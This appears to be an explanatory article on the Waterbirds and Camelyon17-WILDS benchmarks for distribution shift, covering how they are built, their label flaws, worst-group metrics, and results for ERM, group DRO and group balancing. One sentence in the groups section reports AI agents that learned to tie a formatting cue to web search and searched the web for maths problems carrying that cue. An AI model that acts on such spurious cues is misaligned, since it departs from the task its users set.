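# Waterbirds and Camelyon17-WILDS: how the two robustness benchmarks work and what their scores show

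## Distribution shift, shortcuts and the two benchmarks in outline

Waterbirds and Camelyon17-WILDS are public image datasets that machine-learning researchers use to test whether an image classifier stays accurate on images that differ from its training images.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the type of bird in nearly all of the training images but only about half of the test images.

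Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released Camelyon17-WILDS a year later as part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets. Camelyon17-WILDS consists of small squares, called patches, from microscope images of lymph nodes. The classifier predicts whether a patch contains breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. It is trained on patches from three Dutch hospitals and tested on patches from another.

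Researchers call a mismatch between training and test data a distribution shift. Both datasets are still regularly used to study it. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes Waterbirds as a standard benchmark for one kind of shift, and *HypCBC* (2026) describes Camelyon17-WILDS as a standard benchmark for another kind in histopathology, the study of tissue under the microscope.

### Standard training and what its average hides

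An image classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes an image *x* and returns a guess at the label *y*. A loss function ℓ scores each guess, with higher values for worse ones. Standard training, which the field calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the *n* training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

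Every example counts equally in this sum, and no term in it depends on which part of the image led to the answer.

The usual way to check a trained model is to shuffle the data before training and hold some back for testing. The training and test images then come from the same distribution, so the test is in-distribution (ID). A high score is good evidence that the model will do well on more images of the same kind, but poor evidence of how it will do on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which come from other sources or in other proportions.

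In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, distinguishing stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. The paper calls this kind of rule, which works on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution tests, a shortcut.

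They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could predict the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations in data from shortcuts in trained models. A correlation is spurious when a feature irrelevant to the task is correlated with the label, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on that feature. Not every model trained on such data takes the shortcut. Which features are irrelevant depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and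 the bird would be the spurious one.

The survey gives several reasons why a classifier would use the background in Waterbirds even though the bird is in plain view in every image. A label gives the correct class but doesn't show which features determine it. ERM tends to pick up the spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the relevant one, or when the relevant one is noisier. Very large networks can also memorise the few training images that contradict the shortcut and keep using it for all the others.

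In Waterbirds, a high average accuracy can hide this problem. Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the training waterbirds on water and 95% of the training landbirds on land. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the scene would be right on 95% of the training images, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Real networks show a less extreme version of this pattern. With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and scene. The gap did not appear in the training data, where the same network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the images in every combination.

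### Groups, domains and two kinds of shift

Sagawa and colleagues define a group as one value of the label paired with one value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has two labels and two kinds of background, so it has four groups. Its main metric, worst-group accuracy, is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

The same idea gives a rough measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut. Let $R_{\text{avg}}$ be the average loss over all the data and $R_{\max}$ the average loss in the worst group. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures this reliance by the gap $R_{\max} - R_{\text{avg}}$. For the imaginary scene-reading classifier, using error rates instead of losses, the gap is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, close to the largest possible. The paper applies the group framework well outside the bird dataset it came with, to AI agents that learned to link a formatting cue with web search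 and then searched the web for maths problems that carried the cue.

For shifts in general, Koh and colleagues use a notation that covers both benchmarks. They divide the data into domains, numbered 1 to *D*. Each domain *d* has its own fixed distribution $P_d$ over images and labels. The training and test distributions are both mixtures of these components:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

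The weights $q_d$ give the share of the data from each domain. The training and test distributions have the same components and differ only in these weights.

In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. Waterbirds fits this description if its four groups are treated as the domains. The rarest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%. In the test set, waterbirds on land are as common as waterbirds on water.

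Worst-group accuracy is a natural metric when nobody knows in what proportions the four groups will appear in future. The expected loss under any mixture is a weighted average of the four group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The least favourable mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst group. A model with 80% worst-group accuracy will score at least 80% on any mixture of the four groups, give or take sampling error. This guarantee does not cover images outside those groups, such as a bird on a city street.

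In domain generalisation, the training and test domains do not overlap. The domains in Camelyon17-WILDS are five hospitals. Three supply the training images, one supplies the validation images, and one supplies the out-of-distribution (OOD) test images. The metric is average accuracy on the test hospital. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), which uses both benchmarks, sorts them in the same way but calls the hospital case "domain shift".

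A training method can count each image from a Waterbirds group with weight 0.012 many times over, until the rare group matters as much as the common ones. This does not work for a hospital with weight zero, because there are no images to count. The notation also does not tie the unseen hospital's $P_d$ to the others, so in principle it could be anything. The task is feasible only because hospitals resemble one another. Koh and colleagues also included several training hospitals so that a method could learn which features vary between hospitals and stop relying on them.

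Some problems fall under both headings. Another WILDS dataset, of satellite images, tests models on images from later years than any in training (domain generalisation) and scores them on the world region where they perform worst (subpopulation shift).

### A cue by design and cues by accident

A more basic difference than the benchmarks' weights is that Waterbirds tests a known correlation, which its makers constructed. They picked the background as the misleading cue, set its strength at 95%, and recorded each image's background, so anyone can compare a model's accuracy where the cue helps with its accuracy where the cue misleads. Their code also lets other researchers swap the backgrounds or change the group sizes.

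The test images in Camelyon17-WILDS come from a different hospital, and many things change with the hospital, none of them by design. Koh and colleagues mention the patients, the tissue staining and the way the images were taken, and they cite earlier work that points to staining as the main source of variation. The dataset records each patch's hospital and slide, but not the feature that might mislead a classifier, because nobody knows for certain what that feature is.

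The pneumonia shortcut, inferring the label from the hospital, cannot work in Camelyon17-WILDS because Koh and colleagues balanced the data so that each hospital supplies equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. Any drop in accuracy must therefore have another cause. For example, a classifier might call a patch tumour whenever its purple is darker than some threshold. This rule might work tolerably in three laboratories but fail in one that stains everything darker. It would be a shortcut too, but an observer would see only the drop in accuracy and would have to guess the reason.

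A Waterbirds model that fails on waterbirds over land is probably relying on the background, and the group labels make it possible to check. Failure on the Camelyon17-WILDS test hospital is harder to explain, because finding out what about that hospital caused it takes separate work.

### How a tissue slide is made

The lymph nodes come from routine breast cancer care. Surgeons inject a dye or radioactive tracer near the tumour and remove the first lymph node it reaches, the sentinel node, where cancer is most likely to have spread. Whether it has spread matters for treatment. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) gives five-year survival as 99% for localised breast cancer and 85% once it has reached the regional lymph nodes. Pathologists have to search a large area of tissue for deposits that may be as small as a single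 cell, and can miss them.

*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tissue gets onto the slide. Laboratory staff fix it in a formaldehyde solution to stop decay, draw out the water with alcohol, and embed the tissue in paraffin wax. They then shave off slices 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick and mount them on glass. The slices are almost transparent, so staff add two dyes to make the structure visible. Haematoxylin colours the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colours the surrounding material pink. The pair is so common that pathologists write it as H&E. Finally, a scanner turns the slide into a whole-slide image, which is often several gigabytes.

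Colour can change at several of these steps. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* attributes variation to the age and storage temperature of the dye solutions, the thickness of the slice and the preferences of individual pathologists, some of whom like more of one dye than the other. There is no universally accepted objective standard for a good H&E stain. Scanners also add a tint. In an example from *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning*, one scanner produced pinkish images and another more purple ones from the same slides. Dammak and colleagues note that automated staining machines reduce the differences but don't remove them. Colours also drift over time, even within one laboratory.

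Litjens and colleagues collected the source slides for Camelyon17-WILDS from five Dutch centres and scanned them on three makes of scanner, so that the images would reflect the variety that software must handle in practice.

### Why the two teams built them

Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang created Waterbirds for an experiment on training methods. They were studying group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which replaces the average loss in the ERM formula with the loss of the worst group. They wanted to know how it behaves in neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. A network with zero loss on every training image also has zero average loss and zero worst-group loss, so it minimises both objectives.

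To study this, they needed data with known groups. They took two existing datasets, one of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, and one of sentence pairs in which words like "never" correlate with contradiction. They built Waterbirds as the third. The other two datasets contained only as many rare examples as their collectors had happened to find, but because Waterbirds is artificial, the team could paste together enough rare test images to measure accuracy on them properly.

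WILDS grew out of concerns about datasets like Waterbirds. Koh and Sagawa were also its lead authors, working with 21 co-authors, several of them specialists in the fields that the data came from. They listed Waterbirds among the existing benchmarks with synthetic shifts. They considered such datasets useful for controlled experiments, but worried that robustness to a synthetic shift might not transfer to the shifts that occur in real use. For example, some models cope with artificially corrupted images but still fail on a new dataset. One method improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on real satellite images.

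Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if its shift came from a real application, its training data covered several domains, and the shift made standard models substantially worse. They also examined other realistic shifts, including between day and night in driving scenes, but left them out because accuracy hardly fell. The large drops in WILDS are therefore partly a result of selection, and they cannot be used to estimate how often a change of hospital, camera or country harms performance.

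A later version of WILDS added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets. The labelled data and metrics did not change, so older and newer scores are comparable.

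## How Waterbirds is built

### From photographs to composites

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Researchers normally use it to test whether a model can tell similar species apart. For each photograph, CUB supplies the bird's species and a segmentation mask marking the bird's pixels. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene.

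Sagawa and colleagues first reduced the 200 species to two labels, waterbird and landbird. Waterbirds are the species on their lists of seabirds and waterfowl. The seabird list contains gulls, terns, kittiwakes, jaegers, albatrosses, fulmars, frigatebirds, cormorants, pelicans, puffins and auklets. The waterfowl list contains mallards, gadwalls, mergansers, grebes, guillemots and the Pacific loon. Every other species is a landbird. Zoologists would class the guillemot as a seabird, but it would still be labeled a waterbird.

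They then used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are all forests, either bamboo or broadleaf.

Waterbirds uses CUB's official split of 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, with a random 20% of the training photographs moved into a validation set. In the training set, 95% of each type of bird appears on its matching background and 5% on the other. In the validation and test sets, half of each type appears on a land background and half on a water background.

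| Group | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The 4,795 training and 1,199 validation images add up to CUB's 5,994 training photographs, and the test set is the same size as CUB's. So each photograph appears only once, on one background, and the accuracies for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water come from different birds.

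*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* by Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) gives the same four training counts but swaps the names of the birds and backgrounds, so the group of 56 is listed as landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues list the 56 as waterbirds on land. The species rule confirms this, because it counts only 46 of the 200 species as waterbirds, so waterbirds must be the smaller class. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) reports 2,897 test images with matching backgrounds and 2,897 with mismatched ones, and each total is the sum of 2,255 and 642.

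### Two imbalances at once

The classes in Waterbirds are also unequal in size. Landbirds make up about 77% of the training images (3,682 of 4,795) and 78% of the test images. *AIM* (2025) describes the validation and test images as equally distributed across the four groups, but they are split evenly only between land and water backgrounds within each type of bird. Each landbird group in the test set is three and a half times as large as each waterbird group.

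Together the two imbalances make a land background a more reliable clue to the type of bird than a water background. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird. Of the 1,241 with a water background, only 85.2% show a waterbird. When a waterbird appears on land, both the background and the general rarity of waterbirds lead a classifier that has learned these proportions toward the wrong answer.

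The training data has only 56 images of waterbirds on land for 46 waterbird species, an average of little more than one per species. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, shows two black-footed albatrosses, one Laysan albatross and two sooty albatrosses on land.

That copy records each image's species, bird type and background type, so researchers can trace errors to particular species as well as to the four groups.

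### Two averages and a minimum

Papers on Waterbirds usually report two numbers, worst-group accuracy and average accuracy. Let $\text{acc}_g$ be the accuracy on the test images of group *g*, $n_g$ the number of *training* images in that group, and *n* the total number of training images. Then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \text{acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g$$

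Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy on Waterbirds by measuring accuracy in each of the four test groups and weighting each result by that group's share of the skewed training set. This estimates in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new data with the same mixture of groups as the training data, rather than the share of test images that the model gets right. Later papers such as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) use the same weighting.

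Under these weights, the two mismatched groups together make up 5% of the average, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2%. If accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 100% to 60%, the average would fall by less than half a percentage point. This is how the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues could have a high average accuracy but only 60% accuracy on its worst group.

Three hypothetical classifiers show how far the numbers can diverge. The first uses only the background. The second labels every image "landbird". The third correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water.

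| Classifier | Average with training weights | Share of test images correct | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Always "landbird" | 76.8% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Mixed | 96.9% | 86.8% | 60% |

The background-only classifier is right only on matched images, which make up 95.0% of the training images (4,555 of 4,795) but exactly half of the test images. It therefore scores almost as well as the mixed classifier in the first column, but far worse than always giving the same answer in the second.

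As the first two columns show, developers could report the same mixed model's average as 97% or 87%, depending on whether they applied the weights. Comparing averages from two papers therefore means little unless both used the same formula. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't weight the groups.

*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* reports accuracy separately for the matched and mismatched halves of the test set. This shows when a model relies on backgrounds, but landbirds make up 78% of each half, so a model can score well on the mismatched half and still do poorly on waterbirds in forests.

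### How precise the scores are

A group's accuracy is a proportion estimated from a limited number of images. If the true accuracy is *p* and the group contains *m* test images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

At 90% accuracy on 642 images, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 87.7% to 92.3%. Each of the smallest validation groups has only 133 images, so the standard error, also at 90% accuracy, is 2.6 points and the interval runs from about 85% to 95%. Classifying one more of those 133 images correctly raises the group's accuracy by 0.75 points.

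Many differences between methods are of this size. If the errors of two models were independent, the difference between their scores on a group of 642 images would have a standard error of 1.7 points at 90% accuracy. The actual standard error is somewhat smaller, because both models are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Taking the minimum over groups also biases the score slightly downward. When several groups have nearly the same true accuracy, the lowest measured accuracy is on average below all of their true accuracies, because chance pushes one of the groups down.

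Sampling error does not include the variation between training runs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained each configuration five times, with different data orders and starting values for the last layer. The worst-group accuracy of their group DRO models had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across runs, nearly three times the sampling error for 642 images.

The even pairing in the test set keeps the sampling error this low. With the training proportions, only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would be on land, and the standard error at 90% accuracy would be 3.7 points. The validation set would have about 13 such images and a standard error above 8 points. Sagawa and colleagues gave this as their reason for rebalancing both sets. They also acknowledged that a validation set in a real application would usually be as skewed as the training data, making tuning noisier and harder. This matters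 for how fairly the benchmark compares methods.

### What the labels get wrong

The species rule counts some land birds as seabirds. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) lists the species on each side of a task made from Waterbirds, and its 36 "seabirds" include the western meadowlark (a grassland songbird), the western wood pewee (a flycatcher) and the eastern towhee (a large sparrow). These species were probably included by a text search for "tern", since terns are on the list of seabirds and both "western" and "eastern" contain the word.

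Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) also reported the problem in *MaskTune*, and attributed it to similar species names. They published a corrected version of the dataset, but a table of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists the eastern towhee, a landbird, as a waterbird.

The three mislabelled species, out of 200 in total, are all in the waterbird class, which is the smaller one. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so these three account for roughly 87 of the 1,284 test waterbirds, or 7%. A model that classified every bird by its true type would therefore score only about 93% on each of the two waterbird groups. A model trained on the dataset can score higher because the three species are also mislabelled in the training data, so it can learn them as exceptions. The error therefore favours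 models that fit the dataset's labels over models that learned the correct bird types from other data.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also found that some of the photographs from Places already contained birds. An image labeled "landbird" could therefore show a landbird pasted in front of waterbirds. A classifier that responds to the background birds would then misclassify the image for a reason the benchmark isn't meant to test. The researchers removed such images by hand.

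Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% with ERM on their corrected data, and contrasted this with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. The corrections should not get credit for the whole rise, because tuning can produce a larger one. The 60% came from a network trained for 300 passes through the data with ordinary settings. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM on a training set with exactly the original group counts, so presumably without any images removed. They tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters and chose the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Isolating the effect of the faulty labels would require training with the same recipe on both versions of the data.

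*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained recognition, cites an error rate of about 4% in CUB's species labels. Most of these errors probably do little harm in Waterbirds, because a gull labeled as the wrong species of gull is still correctly labeled a waterbird.

Other labels follow the rule but don't match the everyday meanings of "waterbird" and "landbird". The ringed kingfisher, which dives for fish, counts as a landbird. So does the northern waterthrush, a warbler that lives along streams and in swamps. A classifier that had learned to recognise birds that live near water would get both wrong. The label depends on whether a bird's family is on a list, and a model has to learn that list from examples.

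*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that alter a model's internal representations, gives Waterbirds as its example of a dataset with low data quality. The criticism is fair for absolute scores near the top of the scale, but it applies less to large gaps between groups. A few hundred doubtful images cannot explain why a model would fail on almost half of the waterbirds in forests.

### What the pasting leaves behind

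The mask copies only the bird's pixels, so the bird keeps the light and sharpness of its original photograph but loses its shadow, its reflection and the branch it was sitting on. It also gains a hard outline wherever the mask is slightly too wide or too narrow. Many of the scenes are implausible, such as an albatross in a bamboo forest or a woodpecker over the open sea.

These traces appear in all four groups, so they don't by themselves indicate whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. They might show where the bird is, which could make it easier to separate from the background than in an ordinary photograph.

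The cut-outs may also contain a subtler clue to the label. The lower part of a swimming bird is under water in the original photograph, so its cut-out may end in a flat line along the belly, a shape landbirds seldom have. A model could use this line as a sign of a waterbird on any background, and the four groups would not reveal it because they vary only the background. High worst-group accuracy is therefore evidence that a model does not depend on the background, but not that it recognises birds the way a birdwatcher would. How closely the pasted images resemble real photographs of birds in unusual places is a separate question.

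The construction also makes it easy to produce images with only the bird or only the background, which *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses in its experiments. The paper also reverses the task, training networks to name the background so that the bird becomes the misleading cue. These networks could identify backgrounds well when no bird was present, but did poorly when bird and background conflicted. Networks picked up the correlated feature in both directions, so the failure on Waterbirds doesn't require a special preference for backgrounds.

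### Waterbirds-100: no counterexamples

In the standard dataset, 240 training images show a bird on a background that doesn't match its type. The Waterbirds-100 variant has no such images, so every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, but the test set still includes all four groups. *AIM* describes these as the two main versions in use and calls the standard one Waterbirds-95%.

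*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* gets a perfect correlation by discarding the 240 mismatched training images, which leaves 4,555. Pasting those birds onto matching backgrounds instead would keep all 4,795, so papers that use the perfectly correlated variant may have slightly different training sets.

Going from 95% to 100% removes every training image in which the bird and background don't match. In the standard version, a classifier that uses only the background gets 240 training images wrong, and a training method can put more weight on them. In Waterbirds-100 it gets none wrong, so a perfect background classifier has the same training loss as a perfect bird classifier. Group DRO cannot help, since two of its four groups are empty.

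Information about the intended feature has to come from somewhere else, which may be pretraining or a person who says what the model should ignore. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses the second source. It gives the network a small set of image pairs, often less than 3% of the size of the training set. Both images in a pair show the same bird type against different backgrounds. An additional training step makes the network's internal representations of the two images more similar. If the network's answers still differ on too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary training step until the answers agree more often.

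The training data in Waterbirds-100 doesn't show whether the task is to name the bird or the background, because the images are the same for both tasks and the labels differ only in name. The same trained network can therefore be tested on both. In the mismatched test images, the two correct answers are always opposite, so a network that names the bird correctly in 70% of them names the background correctly in the other 30%. No method can score well on both tasks without information about which one is intended.

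## How training methods raise the Waterbirds score

The bird and background conflict in 240 of the Waterbirds training images. These images carry only 5% of the weight in the average loss, so a model trained with ERM can learn little from them or memorise them late in training. Most methods that score well on the benchmark give these images more influence. The methods differ in how they find them and in which part of the network they change.

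Nearly all published comparisons use ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. Researchers usually start from parameters already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rather than from random ones. This earlier training is called pretraining.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

If $g_i$ is the group of image *i* and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group *g*, group DRO looks for

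$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Weighting the loss by group makes the 56 waterbirds on land count as much in total as the 3,498 landbirds on land, and more if their loss is higher. Training requires a group label for every image, but the finished model takes only the image as input.

Finding the worst group exactly would take a pass through all the data before every update. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by keeping a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one. At each step, the algorithm picks a group at random, draws an image from it and computes the loss. It then raises that group's weight according to the loss, rescales all the weights, and updates the network in proportion to the group's new weight:

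$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \, e^{\eta_q \ell} \;\text{(then rescale)} \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell$$

The two constants η set the step sizes. Suppose the four groups start with weights of 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.01, and the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups. After 100 draws from each group, the weight of waterbirds on land rises to about 0.69. In real training, their loss would fall as the network trained with more weight on them, and the weight would shift to whichever group then had the highest loss.

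An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They proved that for convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after *T* steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

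A simpler alternative to group DRO is to fix each group's weight in advance. With a convex loss, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. With a non-convex loss, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a two-point example in which a compromise solution has a loss of 0.6 on its worse point, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution that fits one point well and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

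### The 2019 experiment

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and with group DRO, each under three conditions. The first was standard training, which ran for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with the usual settings. The second used a strong L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and so discourages large parameters. They raised λ from 0.0001, the usual value for this network, to 1. The third was early stopping, after a single epoch.

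| Conditions | Method | Average test accuracy | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | ERM | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 93.2% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

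Under standard conditions, the ERM and group DRO networks both classified every training image correctly, so neither objective had much left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that group DRO does no better than ERM in this situation. Their results on celebrity faces fit that conclusion, with both methods scoring 41.1% on the worst group, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points ahead, far more than sampling error would explain.

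A later comparison supports their conclusion. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports Waterbirds scores of 68.9% for ERM and 68.5% for group DRO, using models trained without early stopping. The group DRO score had a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs. Many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and they can differ greatly in worst-group test accuracy. Comparing a single run of each method is therefore weak evidence about which objective is better once both have reached zero loss.

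The strong L2 penalty prevents the network from fitting every training image, so the choice of objective starts to matter. ERM minimizes the average loss, so its errors fall mostly on images that add little to that average. It classified 97.6% of all training images correctly, but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, and its worst-group training accuracy was 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images.

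Early stopping had a similar effect. After one epoch, the ERM network classified 6.7% of its worst test group correctly, close to the score of a classifier that used only the background. (The training accuracies in these two rows are lower than the test accuracies would suggest, probably because they were recorded while the network was still improving.) Regularisation, the general term for methods like these that limit how closely a network fits its training data, therefore helped group DRO and hurt ERM.

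Even with the penalty, small groups generalised worse under group DRO: accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum. With *C* = 2, the value that worked best on the validation set, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then lowers the small group's loss further to allow for its larger gap. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At *C* = 4, the adjustment was too large and results for the larger groups got worse.

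The final comparison tuned the penalty strength and stopping point for each method, and also *C* for group DRO. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with a fixed weighting that sampled all four groups equally often, and 91.4% with group DRO. Most of the gain over ERM therefore came from balancing the groups, and group DRO's adaptive weights added about three points.

### How far the ERM baseline moves

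Group DRO's 27.7-point lead over ERM in that comparison depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned ERM. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) got 72.6% from ERM, and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* got 74.9%. All the scores below come from ERM on a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Source | Training and tuning | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
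| Sagawa and colleagues | One epoch | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | 300 epochs, usual settings | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Search over penalty and stopping point | 63.7% |
| Izmailov and colleagues | 100 epochs, no tuning for the worst group | 68.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tuned for the worst group | 72.6% |
| *Last Layer Re-Training* | No group labels used | 74.9% |
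| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | Best of 50 configurations for the worst group | 85.5% |

When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues gave group DRO the same number of attempts, it scored 87.1%. That was 1.6 points above ERM, which is less than the 3.4-point standard deviation of group DRO's score across runs.

Their search covered settings that Sagawa and colleagues had held fixed, such as batch size (the number of images per update). They tried batch sizes from 2 to 128, and the best ERM run used 4, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had used 128. The top five ERM configurations ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, so a shorter search could easily have ended up several points lower. ERM was more sensitive to the choice of settings than the methods that use group labels, whose top five configurations were within about two points of each other.

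A new method can therefore look much better than it is when it is compared with a baseline score copied from an old paper. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 89.0% for its own method on ResNet-50 and 60.0% for ERM. It calls its score equal to the best in the literature, although group DRO had reached 91.4% five years earlier. Its table lists group DRO at 97.4% average and 86.0% worst-group accuracy, but these figures come from two different networks in the 2019 experiment. The network with 97.4% average accuracy used standard training, while the one with 86.0% worst-group accuracy used early stopping and had an average accuracy of 93.2%.

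### Balancing the groups

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested two simple ways to remove the correlation from the training data. Reweighting draws images so that each group is equally likely to appear in a batch. Subsampling randomly discards images until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the 4,795 training images.

Subsampling reached 89.1% on the worst group and reweighting 87.6%. Both scored slightly higher than group DRO in the same study, although the differences are within the noise. Subsampling used under 5% of the training images, yet it did at least as well as methods that trained on all of them. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues took this to mean either that the task is too easy or that the other methods make poor use of the extra data.

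Reweighting trains the network on each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times per epoch, and on each image of a landbird on land about once every three epochs. After a few epochs, the network can memorise the 56 images of waterbirds on land without learning anything that helps with new ones. The best reweighted run used a very strong L2 penalty and stopped after three epochs, while the best subsampled run used a penalty a hundred times weaker and continued for about 175 epochs.

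Theory offers a reason for the difference, at least for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, logistic regression without regularisation ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest images. Reweighting does not move the images, so it does not change this final boundary. Removing images can change it, because different images may then be nearest. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues saw the same pattern in deep networks. When they removed early stopping and strong regularisation penalties, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average over four datasets, and reweighting lost 12.

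Izmailov and colleagues also found that reweighting by group scored higher on Waterbirds with early stopping (77.4%) than without it (67.7%). The lower score was below that of their untuned ERM.

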